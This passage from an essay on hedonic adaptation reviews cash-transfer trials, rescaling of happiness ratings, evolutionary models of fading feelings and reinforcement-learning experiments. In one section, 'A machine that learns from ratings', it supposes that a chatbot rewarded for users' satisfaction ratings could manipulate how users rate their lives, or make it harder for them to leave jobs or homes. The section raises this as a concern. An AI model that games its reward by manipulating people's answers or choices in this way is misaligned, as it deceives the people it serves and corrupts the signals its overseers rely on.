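A German trial of nearly the same length had the opposite result. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31, and both gains held roughly constant while the payments lasted. An index combining life satisfaction, mental health and sense of purpose was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the program and still 0.36 higher eighteen months after the last payment.

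Helson's formula predicts that people who had grown used to the extra €1,200 would feel its loss as a drop below their old baseline. They did not, perhaps partly because they had saved about a third of the money, or more than €14,000 over three years. The formula fits one narrower result better, since recipients' satisfaction with their income declined over the three years while their other gains lasted.

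Bohmann and colleagues argue that regular payments limit hedonic adaptation, but the American payments were just as regular. They also note that the German recipients all lived alone when they joined, whereas the American money went to households averaging three people, which is a better explanation for the contrast. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have left recipients freer to spend the money on things they enjoyed. The German sample was small and came from more than two million people who had registered for a basic-income experiment, so some recipients may have wanted to show that the idea works. The researchers think this unlikely to explain their results, and the decline in income satisfaction supports them, since people who wanted to make the program look good would presumably have praised the money first.

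The American raise was also smaller than it looks. Household income in the control group averaged about $48,000 during the trial, up from about $30,000 before it, so the extra $950 a month was 24 percent of what similar households were earning, not 40 percent. Recipients' households also earned about 29 cents less for every dollar they received, mostly because people worked less. They gained free time, but were about 17 percent ahead in cash.

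Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the trial, calls adaptation "a very strong contender" for why the benefit faded in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, but adds that it could be "plenty of other things." Recipients may have expected the money to transform their lives and felt let down when it didn't. Some may have left a job expecting to find another soon. Almost everyone in the trial who left a job expected to find a new one within six months, but only about a third did. New purchases also bring new problems, such as a car break-in. OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?* adds rising prices and the end of pandemic aid as possible explanations. The control group faced these too, so they explain the fading only if they reduced the benefit of the extra money itself. Inflation did so to some extent, but $1,000 kept most of its purchasing power.

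The trial's results on food give the best reason to doubt that adaptation is the full explanation. Recipients reported fewer problems affording food in the first year, and then that improvement faded too. People who get used to having enough food may enjoy it less, but getting used to it doesn't make them run short. Either the recipients' circumstances had worsened relative to the control group's, or the recipients had begun to answer questions about food differently.

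### Neighbors in Kenya

Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison at the start, but a grant can also affect people who don't get it. In its first Kenyan trial, the charity GiveDirectly gave 503 poor households between about $400 and $1,500 each, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipients scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on happiness and 0.17 higher on satisfaction than eligible neighbors who had received nothing. GiveDirectly (2018) reported that the psychological gains were about as large after three years.

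Researchers soon disputed this, because the result depends on whom the recipients are compared with. The Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018) reports that recipients spent $235 a month, their neighbors $188, and households in villages without grants $217. Either the grants raised recipients' spending by only $18 and reduced their neighbors' by $29, or the $217 is unreliable because the researchers sampled the villages without grants differently. The think tank favors the second explanation, since under the first, nine grants per village would have done more than ten times as much harm as good. The same doubt applies to happiness. If watching a neighbor get a metal roof makes people miserable, recipients will look happier than their neighbors without feeling any better. The follow-up study, in the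 passage that GiveDirectly quotes, concluded that lasting effects on anything but assets "remain to be substantiated."

A later trial avoided much of the problem by assigning whole villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018) covered 653 villages. In half of them, every poor household received about $1,000, or three-quarters of a year's spending. Ten months after the last payment, recipients' wellbeing was 0.09 standard deviations higher than that of similar households elsewhere. Wellbeing also rose by 0.11 among their ineligible neighbors. So the grants did not make neighbors miserable, but because people who received nothing gained just as much, the recipients' gain is hard to attribute to owning more. Trade in the village may have picked up, or people may have felt hopeful and rated their lives more generously.

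In *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), GiveDirectly expects ten-year findings from Kenya within a year. The review also describes a Ugandan program in which recipients' lead in earnings had mostly disappeared after nine years, because other people caught up, but returned among men during the pandemic. If happiness had followed the same path, its decline would have looked like adaptation in any study that didn't also track earnings.

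### Why satisfaction can last when mood does not

| Gain | Time of measurement | Life satisfaction | Happiness or mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery prize | 5 to 22 years later | Higher | Happiness slightly higher, not significant |
| $1,000 a month, United States | Each year for three years | Higher in year one only | Better in year one only |
| €1,200 a month, Germany | During three years of payments | +0.43 SD | Mental health +0.31 SD |
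| First Kenyan trial | 9 months after payments began | +0.17 SD | Happiness +0.16 SD, stress −0.26 SD |
| Larger Kenyan trial | 10 months after payments ended | Higher | Depression and stress slightly lower, not significant |

(SD stands for standard deviation.)

In Sweden and in the larger Kenyan trial, money had a clearer effect on life satisfaction than on the other measures. A review of cash programs in poorer countries, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022), found a similar pattern. At an average follow-up of two years, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations for subjective wellbeing and 0.07 for mental health.

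Lindqvist's explanation is that people rate their happiness by how they feel at the moment, and their satisfaction by whether they have what they think they can demand of life. People readily think of their bank balance when a survey asks about life as a whole, but a headache or an argument matters more to how they feel on an ordinary afternoon. Measures of mental health also have less room to improve, because most people aren't depressed to begin with.

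This contrast is easy to overstate. The Swedish winners did report slightly more happiness, and a result that misses statistical significance doesn't show that there was no effect. The Swedish happiness question, "All in all, how happy would you say you are?", also calls for a general judgment and doesn't measure moods as they occur. Both kinds of score stayed up in Germany and came down in the United States. The greatest uncertainty left by the Swedish winners' scores is about experienced wellbeing.

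### When the answer changes and the feeling stays

All these studies rely on people using the scale the same way each time. Suppose that Ana lives in a shack with a leaking roof. She feels 7 out of 10 and answers 7. She moves into a dry house, feels 8 and answers 8. A year later she answers 7 again. Her pleasure may have worn off. Or she may still feel as good as when she moved in, but have seen better houses since, so that a 10 now stands for a better life than it used to. This second possibility is called a scale shift, and it produces the same answers as the first.

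A simple formula shows how much her scale would have to stretch:

answer = 10 × feeling / top

Here "top" is the feeling that Ana would call a 10. At first it is 10, so her answers equal her feelings. If it rises to 11.4, a feeling of 8 produces an answer of 10 × 8 / 11.4, or 7. Her present answer can't reveal whether this has happened, but other questions can:

| A year after the move, Ana rates | If her pleasure faded | If her scale stretched |
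|---|---|---|
| Her life now | 7 | 7 |
| Her life in the shack | 7 | 6.1 |
| A fictional neighbor whose life she would once have called a 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| A bad day that feels like a 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Asking people to re-rate their past is the most direct test. If Ana now gives her old life a 6.1, her life has improved by 0.9 points on her present scale, close to the true gain of 1 that her original answers did not show. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik applied this idea to old American surveys that had asked people to rate both their present and their past lives. The uncorrected ratings barely rose in half a century, but after correction for rescaling they rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in step with income, health and education. If the correction is right, part of what economists attributed to adaptation was a change in what people meant by the numbers.

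This method's weakness is that it relies on memory. The same two economists had earlier compared people's recollections with the answers they gave years before. They found that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved, and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have worsened. So Ana may remember the shack as a 6.1 because she is happy today, even if her scale hasn't changed. The correction for the American data could contain some of this bias, so the true rise was probably smaller than the corrected figures, though not necessarily zero.

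Anchoring vignettes test whether people's standards have changed without relying on their memory. The researcher describes an invented person's income, marriage and health, and asks respondents to rate that person's life on the scale they use for their own. If Ana's rating of the same description drops after she moves, her standards have risen. In a study of people over 50 in ten European countries, differences in how people used the scale accounted for much of the variation in life satisfaction between countries. That shows that different people use the scale differently. Explaining why a gain in reported happiness fades requires knowing whether the same person's use of the scale changes over time, and most vignette studies have not followed people through a gain. The method also assumes that people judge strangers' lives as they judge their own. Ana could easily start rating other people's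 homes lower while remaining delighted with hers.

Another approach is to ask people about their feelings as they occur, which gives them less reason to compare their whole lives with an ideal. Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them to rate their mood throughout a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group. This is better evidence of real adaptation than a yearly rating of life, because rescaling alone could explain it only if patients reinterpreted words like "pleasant" many times a day. They could have done so, however, and nobody had sampled their moods before they fell ill. The American cash trial provides a weaker version of the same check. It measured how often people had pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which is harder to reinterpret than a rating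 out of 10, and this measure fell back along with life satisfaction. A scale shift is therefore probably not the main explanation in that trial.

Finally, researchers can compare answers with behavior. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used data on about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia, and found that the lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave it. The relation was nearly linear, so scores must carry real information, and a step from 7 to 8 means about as much as a step from 4 to 5. But the relation could hold across a whole population even if individuals changed how they used the scale. A more telling test would compare a family that answers 7 two years after receiving a house with one that answered 7 in a shack, to see whether they are equally eager to move.

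Physical measures can be hard to interpret. Recipients in the first Kenyan trial reported much less stress, but their average level of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not change. Either they exaggerated their relief or cortisol is a poor measure of it. Reports of how people spend their time are sometimes more helpful. The German recipients said that each week they slept at least an hour more and spent 1.3 more hours with friends. People can misreport hours too, but an hour is a fixed unit, so its meaning doesn't change when their expectations rise.

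These tests show that people use happiness scales differently and that some probably change how they use them, but they do not show that fading in general is an illusion. For the slum families the question is still open, because either real fading or a change in how they used the scale could lower their reported satisfaction with a roof that stayed dry.

### A machine that learns from ratings

A system that learned from Ana's three answers could not tell which explanation was right. If it assumed her pleasure had faded, it might give her a drug or a stream of novelties to restore it. If she still felt 8, she would suffer the side effects of a treatment she didn't need. The system could also make the opposite mistake and do nothing after her pleasure had gone, because Ana might keep answering 8 out of gratitude.

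Rewarding a machine for her answers creates a worse problem. On her stretched scale, she would have to feel 9.1 before she answered 8. Making her feel that much better might take a better job or a cure for her back pain. But the machine could get the same 8 without changing how she feels, by returning the top of her scale to 10. It could steer her away from pictures of nicer houses, or remind her of the leaking shack just before asking the question. A chatbot rewarded for its users' weekly ratings could find such tricks by trial and error, without recognizing them as deceptive.

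Vignettes and questions about the past could expose this, as long as the answers don't affect the machine's reward. If they did, the machine would have an incentive to influence how Ana rates the fictional neighbor too. Behavior is harder to manipulate, but a machine rewarded when few people leave their jobs or homes could increase its reward by making it harder to leave.

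## Evolutionary models of why feelings fade

Several economists have argued that a hunter whose delight in a kill wore off in a week would make better decisions and leave more descendants than one who was still delighted with last year's kill. The best-known version of this argument is the model in Rayo and Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, final version published in 2007).

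Their model assumes that feelings guide choices, although natural selection could have given people fixed instructions instead. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain that local conditions change too quickly for fixed instructions to work. Genes can't specify which valley has ripe fruit this month, but they can make fruit taste good so that people look for it themselves. People also couldn't learn by trying things and seeing which produce more children, because they have too few children to learn from. Suppose that one way of life yields two children with a probability of 2/3 and one child otherwise, while another yields two with a probability of 1/3 and one otherwise. Someone who tried each once and kept whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, would settle on the worse one a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better one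 avoids this mistake because it draws on the experience of many ancestors.

### Ten levels of happiness

In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager chooses an action, such as climbing a particular tree. The haul of fruit is the average for that action plus or minus some luck, and the forager's happiness depends on the haul. The forager compares actions by the average happiness each would bring. Foragers whose feelings lead them to larger hauls have more descendants, so natural selection favors whatever link between fruit and happiness produces the most fruit. Fruit stands for anything that helped human ancestors reproduce, including health, sex and the welfare of friends and kin.

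Rayo and Becker add two limits, without which any link between fruit and happiness would work as long as more fruit felt better. First, happiness has a floor and a ceiling, because a brain has only so many neurons. Second, the forager cannot rank two actions if their average happiness is too similar. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite some evidence for the ceiling. When researchers electrically stimulated the brain's pleasure centers, neurons there fired faster as the current rose, until more current made no difference.

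Neither limit would matter without the other. If happiness had no ceiling, it could rise steeply enough with the amount of fruit to make every difference noticeable. A narrow range of happiness would also be enough if people could notice any difference in it, however small. With both limits, it matters which hauls the range covers.

Suppose a forager can distinguish ten levels of happiness, and trees yield from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit. If the levels cover the whole range evenly, a tree that yields 62 pieces and one that yields 67 both feel like a 7. If the levels cover only 60 to 70, the range of this season's trees, the same two trees feel like a 3 and an 8. Any yield below 60 then feels like a 1, and any yield above 70 feels like a 10.

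| Where the ten levels lie | 52 pieces | 62 pieces | 67 pieces | 69 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 0 to 100 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Recentered on 60 to 70 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Still on 40 to 50 after life has improved | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moving with circumstances, but with 65 always felt as a 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, a forager has moved from a poor valley to a rich one and never got used to it. He feels a 10 whichever tree he climbs, and he would feel no worse if his haul fell from 69 to 52. A wellbeing maximizer that stopped gains from fading would put people in his position. In the fourth row, the baseline stays near the ceiling but the scale can still move. This forager can still tell a bad haul from a mediocre one, but he can no longer feel the difference between 67 and 69.

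Recentering helps the forager make ordinary choices more precisely, but it also makes it harder to tell how bad a disaster is. In the second row, a haul of 52 and a haul of 5 both feel like a 1.

### Adding luck

Luck makes the problem harder because the forager learns how a climb turned out but not how wise it was. Suppose one tree yields 65 pieces on average and another yields 60, and each yield is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average happiness from each tree, on a scale from 0 to 1, under four possible links between yield and happiness.

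| Link between fruit and happiness | Better tree | Worse tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 to 100 pieces | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Full happiness from 40 pieces up, none below | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.017 |
| Full happiness from 65 pieces up, none below | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Full happiness from 90 pieces up, none below | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

If the forager can't notice differences smaller than 0.1, only the third link leads to the better tree. Rayo and Becker prove that an all-or-nothing link like this is the best possible in their model. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks toward zero, the best threshold approaches the haul the forager can expect from the best available action.

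Real people also have moods between bliss and misery. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker add a penalty for extreme feelings, which can smooth the sudden jump into an S-shaped curve that is steepest around the expected outcome. This curve resembles the one Kahneman and Tversky drew for gains and losses, so the model gives a reason to think that moods might follow a similar curve to decisions under risk.

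In the second link, someone used to 40 pieces keeps that threshold in a valley that yields 65. He is happy 99 percent of the time if he chooses well and 98 percent if he chooses badly.

### Why the threshold moves

The threshold has to follow the haul the forager can expect, which past hauls help to predict. If conditions drift randomly from one season to the next, the best forecast is the last haul, so the forager feels happy only when he beats it. If conditions depend on several earlier seasons, the best threshold is a weighted average of past hauls, with a constant added in some cases. Frederick and Loewenstein's formula for the adaptation level is a special case, in which the weights shrink by a fixed proportion with each step into the past and add up to one. Frederick and Loewenstein assumed this gradual adjustment, whereas Rayo and Becker derive it from the best way to forecast.

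In the model, only luck makes a well-adapted forager happy or unhappy. His average happiness is the same in every period, no matter how much fruit he has learned to collect.

Other people's hauls also help the forager judge his own. If a drought hits the whole valley, a poor haul doesn't mean that he chose badly, and he can tell this because his neighbors also collected little. The best threshold therefore rises and falls with what the neighbors collect. When Rayo and Becker combine this with habit, happiness depends on how much a person's haul has changed compared with how much everyone else's has. A neighbor who has always been richer then hurts less than one who has just become richer. On this account, part of hedonic adaptation is getting over other people's success, so an AI that removed adaptation would also stop people from getting over it.

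The model predicts that people will return to the same average happiness after any lasting change. This fits the survey results for German newlyweds and widows, but not those for men who remained unemployed. Rayo and Becker allow that adaptation may vary between kinds of goods, but they don't model this variation.

### Rare outcomes and false expectations

The all-or-nothing link concentrates all the sensitivity at one point. Arthur Robson had worked out a more gradual version in 2001, and Nick Netzer refined it in 2009. In both, a person meets pairs of options at random and chooses blindly if both fall within the same level of happiness. Let f be how common outcomes of a certain size are, and w the width of each level there. The chance that both options fall within a particular level is proportional to (f·w)², and there are 1/w levels per unit of outcome, so

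mistakes per unit ∝ f²·w

Robson's version minimizes the number of mistakes. With a fixed total number of levels, the best design then makes the number of levels per unit proportional to f. Netzer's version also counts what each mistake costs. Confusing 62 with 63 costs less than confusing 62 with 72, and the average cost of a mistake grows with w:

loss per unit ∝ f²·w²

The best number of levels per unit is then proportional to f^(2/3). If outcomes in one range are eight times as common as in another, that range gets eight times as many levels per unit under Robson's rule and four times as many under Netzer's. A person built on Netzer's rule would therefore have more levels of feeling for rare events, including disasters, than one built on Robson's.

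Robson and Samuelson add a second period, so that what a person does now affects what they can achieve later. After a success, the best design raises the target for the next period. But people who expected this would see less point in succeeding. The two economists conclude that natural selection "systematically misleads" people about how their choices will feel. In their example, people elsewhere expect that moving to California would make them much happier because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than anyone else.

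Rayo and Becker noticed a related problem. Someone who knows that today's haul sets tomorrow's threshold might slack off to keep the threshold low. This fails if the threshold depends on what the person could have achieved rather than what they did achieve. Likewise, if thresholds simply follow past income, a tax system that made incomes rise over people's lives could make people happier in the long run. It would not if people adjust their expectations to the policy. A wellbeing maximizer might therefore try to deliver improvements gradually before it tried to alter adaptation, though the benefit could disappear once people came to expect the improvements.

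### Fading as an incentive

Other accounts emphasize motivation more than measurement. In *Happiness is a Warm Gun*, Bottan and Pérez Truglia (2008) propose that past happiness may reduce present happiness, and compare this to an addiction that pushes people to maximize their reproductive success. Perez-Truglia (2012), in *On the causes and consequences of hedonic adaptation*, linked adaptation to the difference between the utility that guides a decision and the utility a person then experiences. The blog post *Do We Get Used to Stuff, But Not Friends?* makes a similar point by likening adaptation to friction, without which nobody could run. People have to get hungry again before they will leave the couch to look for another meal.

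Hunger is a misleading example, however. It returns because the body has used up the food, and people can want lunch while still enjoying their house as much as ever. The difference in pleasure between eating and not eating motivates them, and a higher baseline doesn't change that difference as long as lunch still adds as much pleasure. Lasting happiness weakens the incentive only if it brings people too close to the upper limit of happiness, or if each new pleasure adds less than the last. The first possibility is Rayo and Becker's argument again, and the second would need separate evidence.

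Bottan and Pérez Truglia also tested their idea with data from a British panel survey. They suggest that people in modern conditions may have found a way to make life satisfaction last, in which case the mechanism no longer works as it once did.

### Hedonic capital

Graham and Oswald (2006), in *Hedonic Capital*, explain fading without any moving threshold. They define hedonic capital as a person's stock of psychological resources, such as friendships, health, self-esteem and meaningful work. The stock produces a flow of energy, which the person can either enjoy now or spend on maintaining the stock. Friendships lapse if nobody calls, so part of the stock disappears every month. When the stock is steady, maintenance exactly replaces what disappears, and

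happiness = z·√k − d·k

where *k* is the stock, *d* the share of it that disappears each month, and *z* how efficiently the person turns resources into energy. The square root means that a tenth friend adds less than a second one. Graham and Oswald set *d* at 8 percent, so that a person who did no maintenance would lose almost two-thirds of the stock within a year.

With *z* equal to 1, happiness is highest when the stock is about 39. That stock produces 6.25 units of energy, half of which goes to maintenance, leaving 3.1 for happiness. Suppose the stock suddenly doubles to 78, perhaps because the person joins a club. It now produces 8.8 units, but maintaining all of it would take 6.25 and leave only 2.6 for happiness. The person does better to let some friendships lapse and enjoy the extra energy while it lasts. Happiness jumps and then declines, even though the person never becomes numb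 to anything.

Gains fade by themselves, but to recover from a loss a person must build something new, which someone in solitary confinement cannot do. Because recovery depends on opportunity, this might help explain why unemployed people recover so little. A loss can also reduce *z*, in which case happiness settles at a permanently lower level.

If Graham and Oswald are right, stopping the fading directly would be a mistake, since the person would have to spend more and more energy on maintenance. Reducing *d*, the share of the stock lost each month, would work much better. Lowering it to 4 percent would double the highest sustainable happiness to 6.25. An AI might reduce *d* somewhat by helping people stay in touch with their friends.

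The model's fit to the data is weak evidence for it, because Graham and Oswald chose the 8 percent and the square root to reproduce a half-life of about one year. In *Hedonic capital, adaptation and resilience* (Graham and Oswald, 2010), they also assume that happier people have healthier or otherwise more successful offspring, so natural selection favors happiness to some extent. They regard their account as complementary to Rayo and Becker's. Happiness could both measure how well a person is doing and motivate them to do better.

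### Simulated populations

In two simulations, populations of artificial creatures evolved. In *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing*, Rusk (2022) simulated 300 individuals who met 80 kinds of situation over 200 rounds. Some situations raised their fitness and others lowered it, and the largest effects were the rarest. The individuals learned to predict how good or bad each situation would be, and their emotions equaled the prediction error, the gap between what they got and what they expected. At the end of each generation, the fittest 10 percent bred with members of the fittest 60 percent. Rusk ran 80 generations.

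By the last generation, prediction errors for fairly common threats were two to three times as large as those for comparable opportunities. The inherited values for threats and opportunities were mostly similar in size, but individuals had become good at avoiding threats. They therefore met threats less often, their predictions decayed between encounters, and each new threat surprised them more. If the same is true of people, someone with a very safe life would be frightened less often but more intensely each time.

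Rusk then made one situation twenty times as frequent for 40 rounds. Wellbeing jumped and then returned almost to its old level. When the change ended, wellbeing overshot in the opposite direction. Individuals tended to adapt faster and more fully to good changes than to bad ones, although the German marriage and widowhood figures don't show that pattern.

The simulation doesn't show that fading helped individuals survive. Rusk built fading into all of them by having each one learn to predict and feel only its prediction errors, so selection couldn't favor those who adapted over those who didn't. Rusk also adjusted the parameters by hand until the model worked as intended.

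Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, made agents with different temperaments compete. They put 400 agents on a grid with food and let half of them reproduce, choosing those that did best after subtracting the energy they spent. Each agent had a momentary happiness and a longer-term contentment based on it. An agent searched farther away when its motivation exceeded a running average of its past motivation.

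In one experiment, half of the agents gave rises in happiness four times as much weight as falls, and the other half did the reverse. Without poison, the agents that weighted rises more won in all four food layouts that Gao and Edelman tried. The results were much the same when 10 percent of the items were poison, but at 70 percent, the agents that weighted falls more won in all four. An AI that dulled people's response to bad news might therefore do little harm in a safe environment and a great deal in a dangerous one.

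Another experiment comes closer to varying how long feelings last. Some agents based their contentment on the last two rounds and others on the last eight. Agents with the longer memory did better when food was scarce or moderately plentiful, and those with the shorter memory did better when it was abundant. So feelings that fade sooner were not always better, even for survival. But the agents could not learn during their lives, and all of them measured motivation against their own past, so the experiment never tested an agent without any adaptation. The paper's abstract describes comparison with neighbors as especially harmful to survival when food is scarce, but in the experiment the agents that gave comparison the most weight did best under scarcity.

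### What selection favored and what people value

Even if one of these models is correct, it explains only why fading helped people's ancestors reproduce, which doesn't make fading good for the people who experience it. In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager who permanently doubles the amount of fruit he gathers ends up no happier on average than before. This doesn't count as a failure in the model because natural selection favored gathering more fruit. Rusk similarly suggests that people mispredict their happiness because their motivational system serves evolutionary fitness better than happiness.

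Conditions have also changed since these traits evolved. Graham and Oswald give the example of a taste for high-calorie food, which kept people alive when food was scarce but now makes many people ill. Restlessness could be similar. It led foragers to move to the next tree before they went hungry, but it may lead a well-paid lawyer to take a job with longer hours and no time for friends.

The evolutionary origin of fading still matters because much of what helped people reproduce is also valuable in itself. People want to be healthy, keep their friends and protect their children, regardless of what natural selection favored. If they could no longer feel the difference between a good friendship and a bad one, they would probably lose something they care about as well as something that once helped them reproduce.

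They might be able to rely on other guides. The forager who feels a 10 at every tree could count the fruit, and an AI could tell him that 67 is more than 62. People already consult bank statements and blood tests without waiting to feel poor or ill. But Robson and Robalino argue that the brain activity behind utility drives choices rather than merely reflecting them. If so, a person could know which option was better and still not feel motivated to take it.

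### How much a wider range would change

Engineers might be able to lift the biological limit on how many levels of feeling a person can distinguish. With a hundred levels instead of ten, the forager could spread them over the whole range from 0 to 100 and still tell 62 from 63. He would have the precision of the recentered scale without having to adapt. Rayo and Becker accept that a wider range of feeling would lead to better choices, and suppose that brains don't have one because it would take more resources. Someone with a full refrigerator may be able to spare those resources even if a hungry forager could not.

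One reply is that every finite system has a limited range and some noise. Computers have the same limits and handle them with a floating decimal point, which Rayo and Becker compare to adaptation. This is true but proves little, because a finite range can still be wide enough. A bathroom scale that reads up to 150 kilograms in steps of 100 grams has 1,500 levels, so it doesn't need to be recentered when someone gains weight.

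A better reply is that the smallest noticeable difference may grow in proportion to the quantity being judged, which Robson and Samuelson say would be more realistic. Suppose people notice a change in happiness only if it is at least 10 percent. Ten noticeable steps then require the top of the range to be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as intense as the bottom. A hundred steps require it to be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as intense. In that case, engineers could add few noticeable steps by making pleasure more intense, and would have to make the brain less noisy so that people could notice smaller changes.

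Lasting gains would eventually use up a wider range too. Someone who gained 2 points every year and never adapted would reach the top of even a 100-point scale after fifty years. A tenfold increase in range might be enough for most of a human life, but not for a much longer one.

The argument is weakest against raising the floor and the ceiling together. Rayo and Becker set them at 0 and 1 only for convenience. The forager would make the same choices if the floor were mild contentment and the ceiling ecstasy, as long as the levels between them were equally distinct and kept moving with his circumstances. The main reason for caution, from Rayo and Becker's appendix, is that an intermediate level of happiness may be healthiest for the body, as it is with blood sugar. To see what would follow, they assume that departing from this level is harmful, but they don't estimate how harmful.

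## Simulated learning agents and experiments on momentary happiness

Fading might also help individuals learn. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error. Researchers use them as simplified models of animals and people. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives a number called a reward, and it learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. Researchers can build agents with and without habituation and compare how much each kind achieves. This comparison was not possible in Rusk's simulation because all of its creatures adapted.

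Agents usually count later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the value of a situation is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from it:

value = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Suppose that Ruth's job gives her a reward of 2 every day and will go on doing so indefinitely. If γ is 0.9, her situation has a value of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which adds up to 20. One morning a letter offers her a job worth 3 a day, starting tomorrow. That job has a value of 30. The prediction error compares what she gets, including the prospects she now sees, with what she expected:

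prediction error = reward + γ × new value − expected value = 2 + 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 9

On her first day in the new job she receives a reward of 3 and her prospects are worth 30, but she already expected 30, so the prediction error is 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. All of the surprise came when she got the letter. Something similar may explain why the German newlyweds were already more satisfied in the year before the wedding.

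If Ruth had instead been moved without warning and had fully revised her estimate from experience every evening, her prediction error would have been 1 on the first day, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Her reward would have stayed at 3 throughout. So prediction errors fade much as feelings do in Helson's theory, even when rewards don't.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

Now add a constant *c* to every reward that Ruth will ever receive. Each value rises by

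c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With *c* = 5 and γ = 0.9, that is 50. The old job is now worth 70 and the new one 80, so she prefers the new one by 10, as before. The letter also produces the same prediction error, since 7 + 0.9 × 80 − 70 = 9. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions). *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this result and adds that multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy either. The mathematical case for baseline raising is that adding a constant keeps the gradient the same.

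The result fails when actions affect how long the rewards continue. Suppose a cleaning robot receives −1 a minute until the floor is clean and the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, finishing in five minutes is worth about −4.1 and never finishing is worth −10, so the robot should clean the floor. If 2 is added to every reward, finishing is worth about +4.1 and never finishing is worth +10, so the robot should never finish.

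The same problem applies to people, because their choices affect how long they live. Suppose a climb would give Ruth one extra reward of 4 but carries a 10 percent risk of death. If the rest of her life has a value of 20, the risk lowers her expected value by 2, so the climb is worth it. If her baseline rises and the rest of her life has a value of 70, the risk lowers her expected value by 7, so she should stay at home. The higher baseline would change what she does by making her more careful, though many people would count that as an improvement.

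The result also fails if rewards have a ceiling, as it did for Rayo and Becker's forager. If no reward can exceed 10, adding 8 gives both of Ruth's jobs the same reward of 10 a day.

The third exception is temporary but may matter more in practice. The best policy stays the same, but an agent that is still learning may take longer to find it. Suppose Ruth knows her old job is worth 20 and guesses that an untried one is worth 25. She would try it. But if every reward rises by 5 before she does, she will soon learn that the old job is now worth 70, while she may still guess 25 for the new one and so never leave. Sun and colleagues make this point about artificial agents whose estimates start near zero. Raising all rewards makes such agents stick to what they know, and lowering all rewards makes them explore. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent found the way out sooner when a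 constant was subtracted from every reward than when it used a standard method that adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares. Engineers who raised a person's baseline would therefore also have to raise what that person expected from untried things.

### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ran the most direct test of whether habituation and comparison help an agent learn. They separated the task's actual reward, such as food, from the reward that the agent learned from, which they defined as

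f = w₁·Objective + w₂·Expect + w₃·Compare

Objective is the actual reward *r*. Expect is *r* − Q, where Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, so Expect shrinks as the agent gets used to a good thing. Compare is *r* − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level the designers chose. The three weights run from 0 to 1. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels and learning speeds, in 100 versions of each world. They scored every agent by the actual reward it collected, regardless of the reward signal it had learned from.

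The worlds were grids of squares with walls. One square held food worth 1, a few held poison worth −1, and some were traps that the agent could hardly leave. All other squares were worth 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was, and one move in ten went astray. In the simplest world, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and could stay on the food once it found it. In another, it landed on a random square each time it ate. In a third, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The fourth was a larger grid with the food about twice as far away. The table shows the average score of the best agent of each kind.

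| World | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may sit on it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved away after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, agent moved away after each meal | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Most of the benefit came from comparing rewards with an aspiration level. In the simple world, the best comparing agent had an aspiration level of 0.9, so every empty square gave it −0.9. It soon rated visited squares below unvisited ones, so it moved on to new ones until it found the food. An agent that learned only from actual rewards gave every empty square a value of 0, visited or not, and wandered at random.

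Habituation made almost no difference when the food stayed in one place. It helped a good deal when the food moved, because an agent that had gotten used to the food did not keep overrating the food's old location. Even when the food moved, though, an agent with comparison alone scored 2,669, and adding habituation raised the score by only 177. Some of that gain may be luck, because the combined agent had more settings to tune, and Dubey and colleagues scored the agents in the same 100 worlds they had used for tuning.

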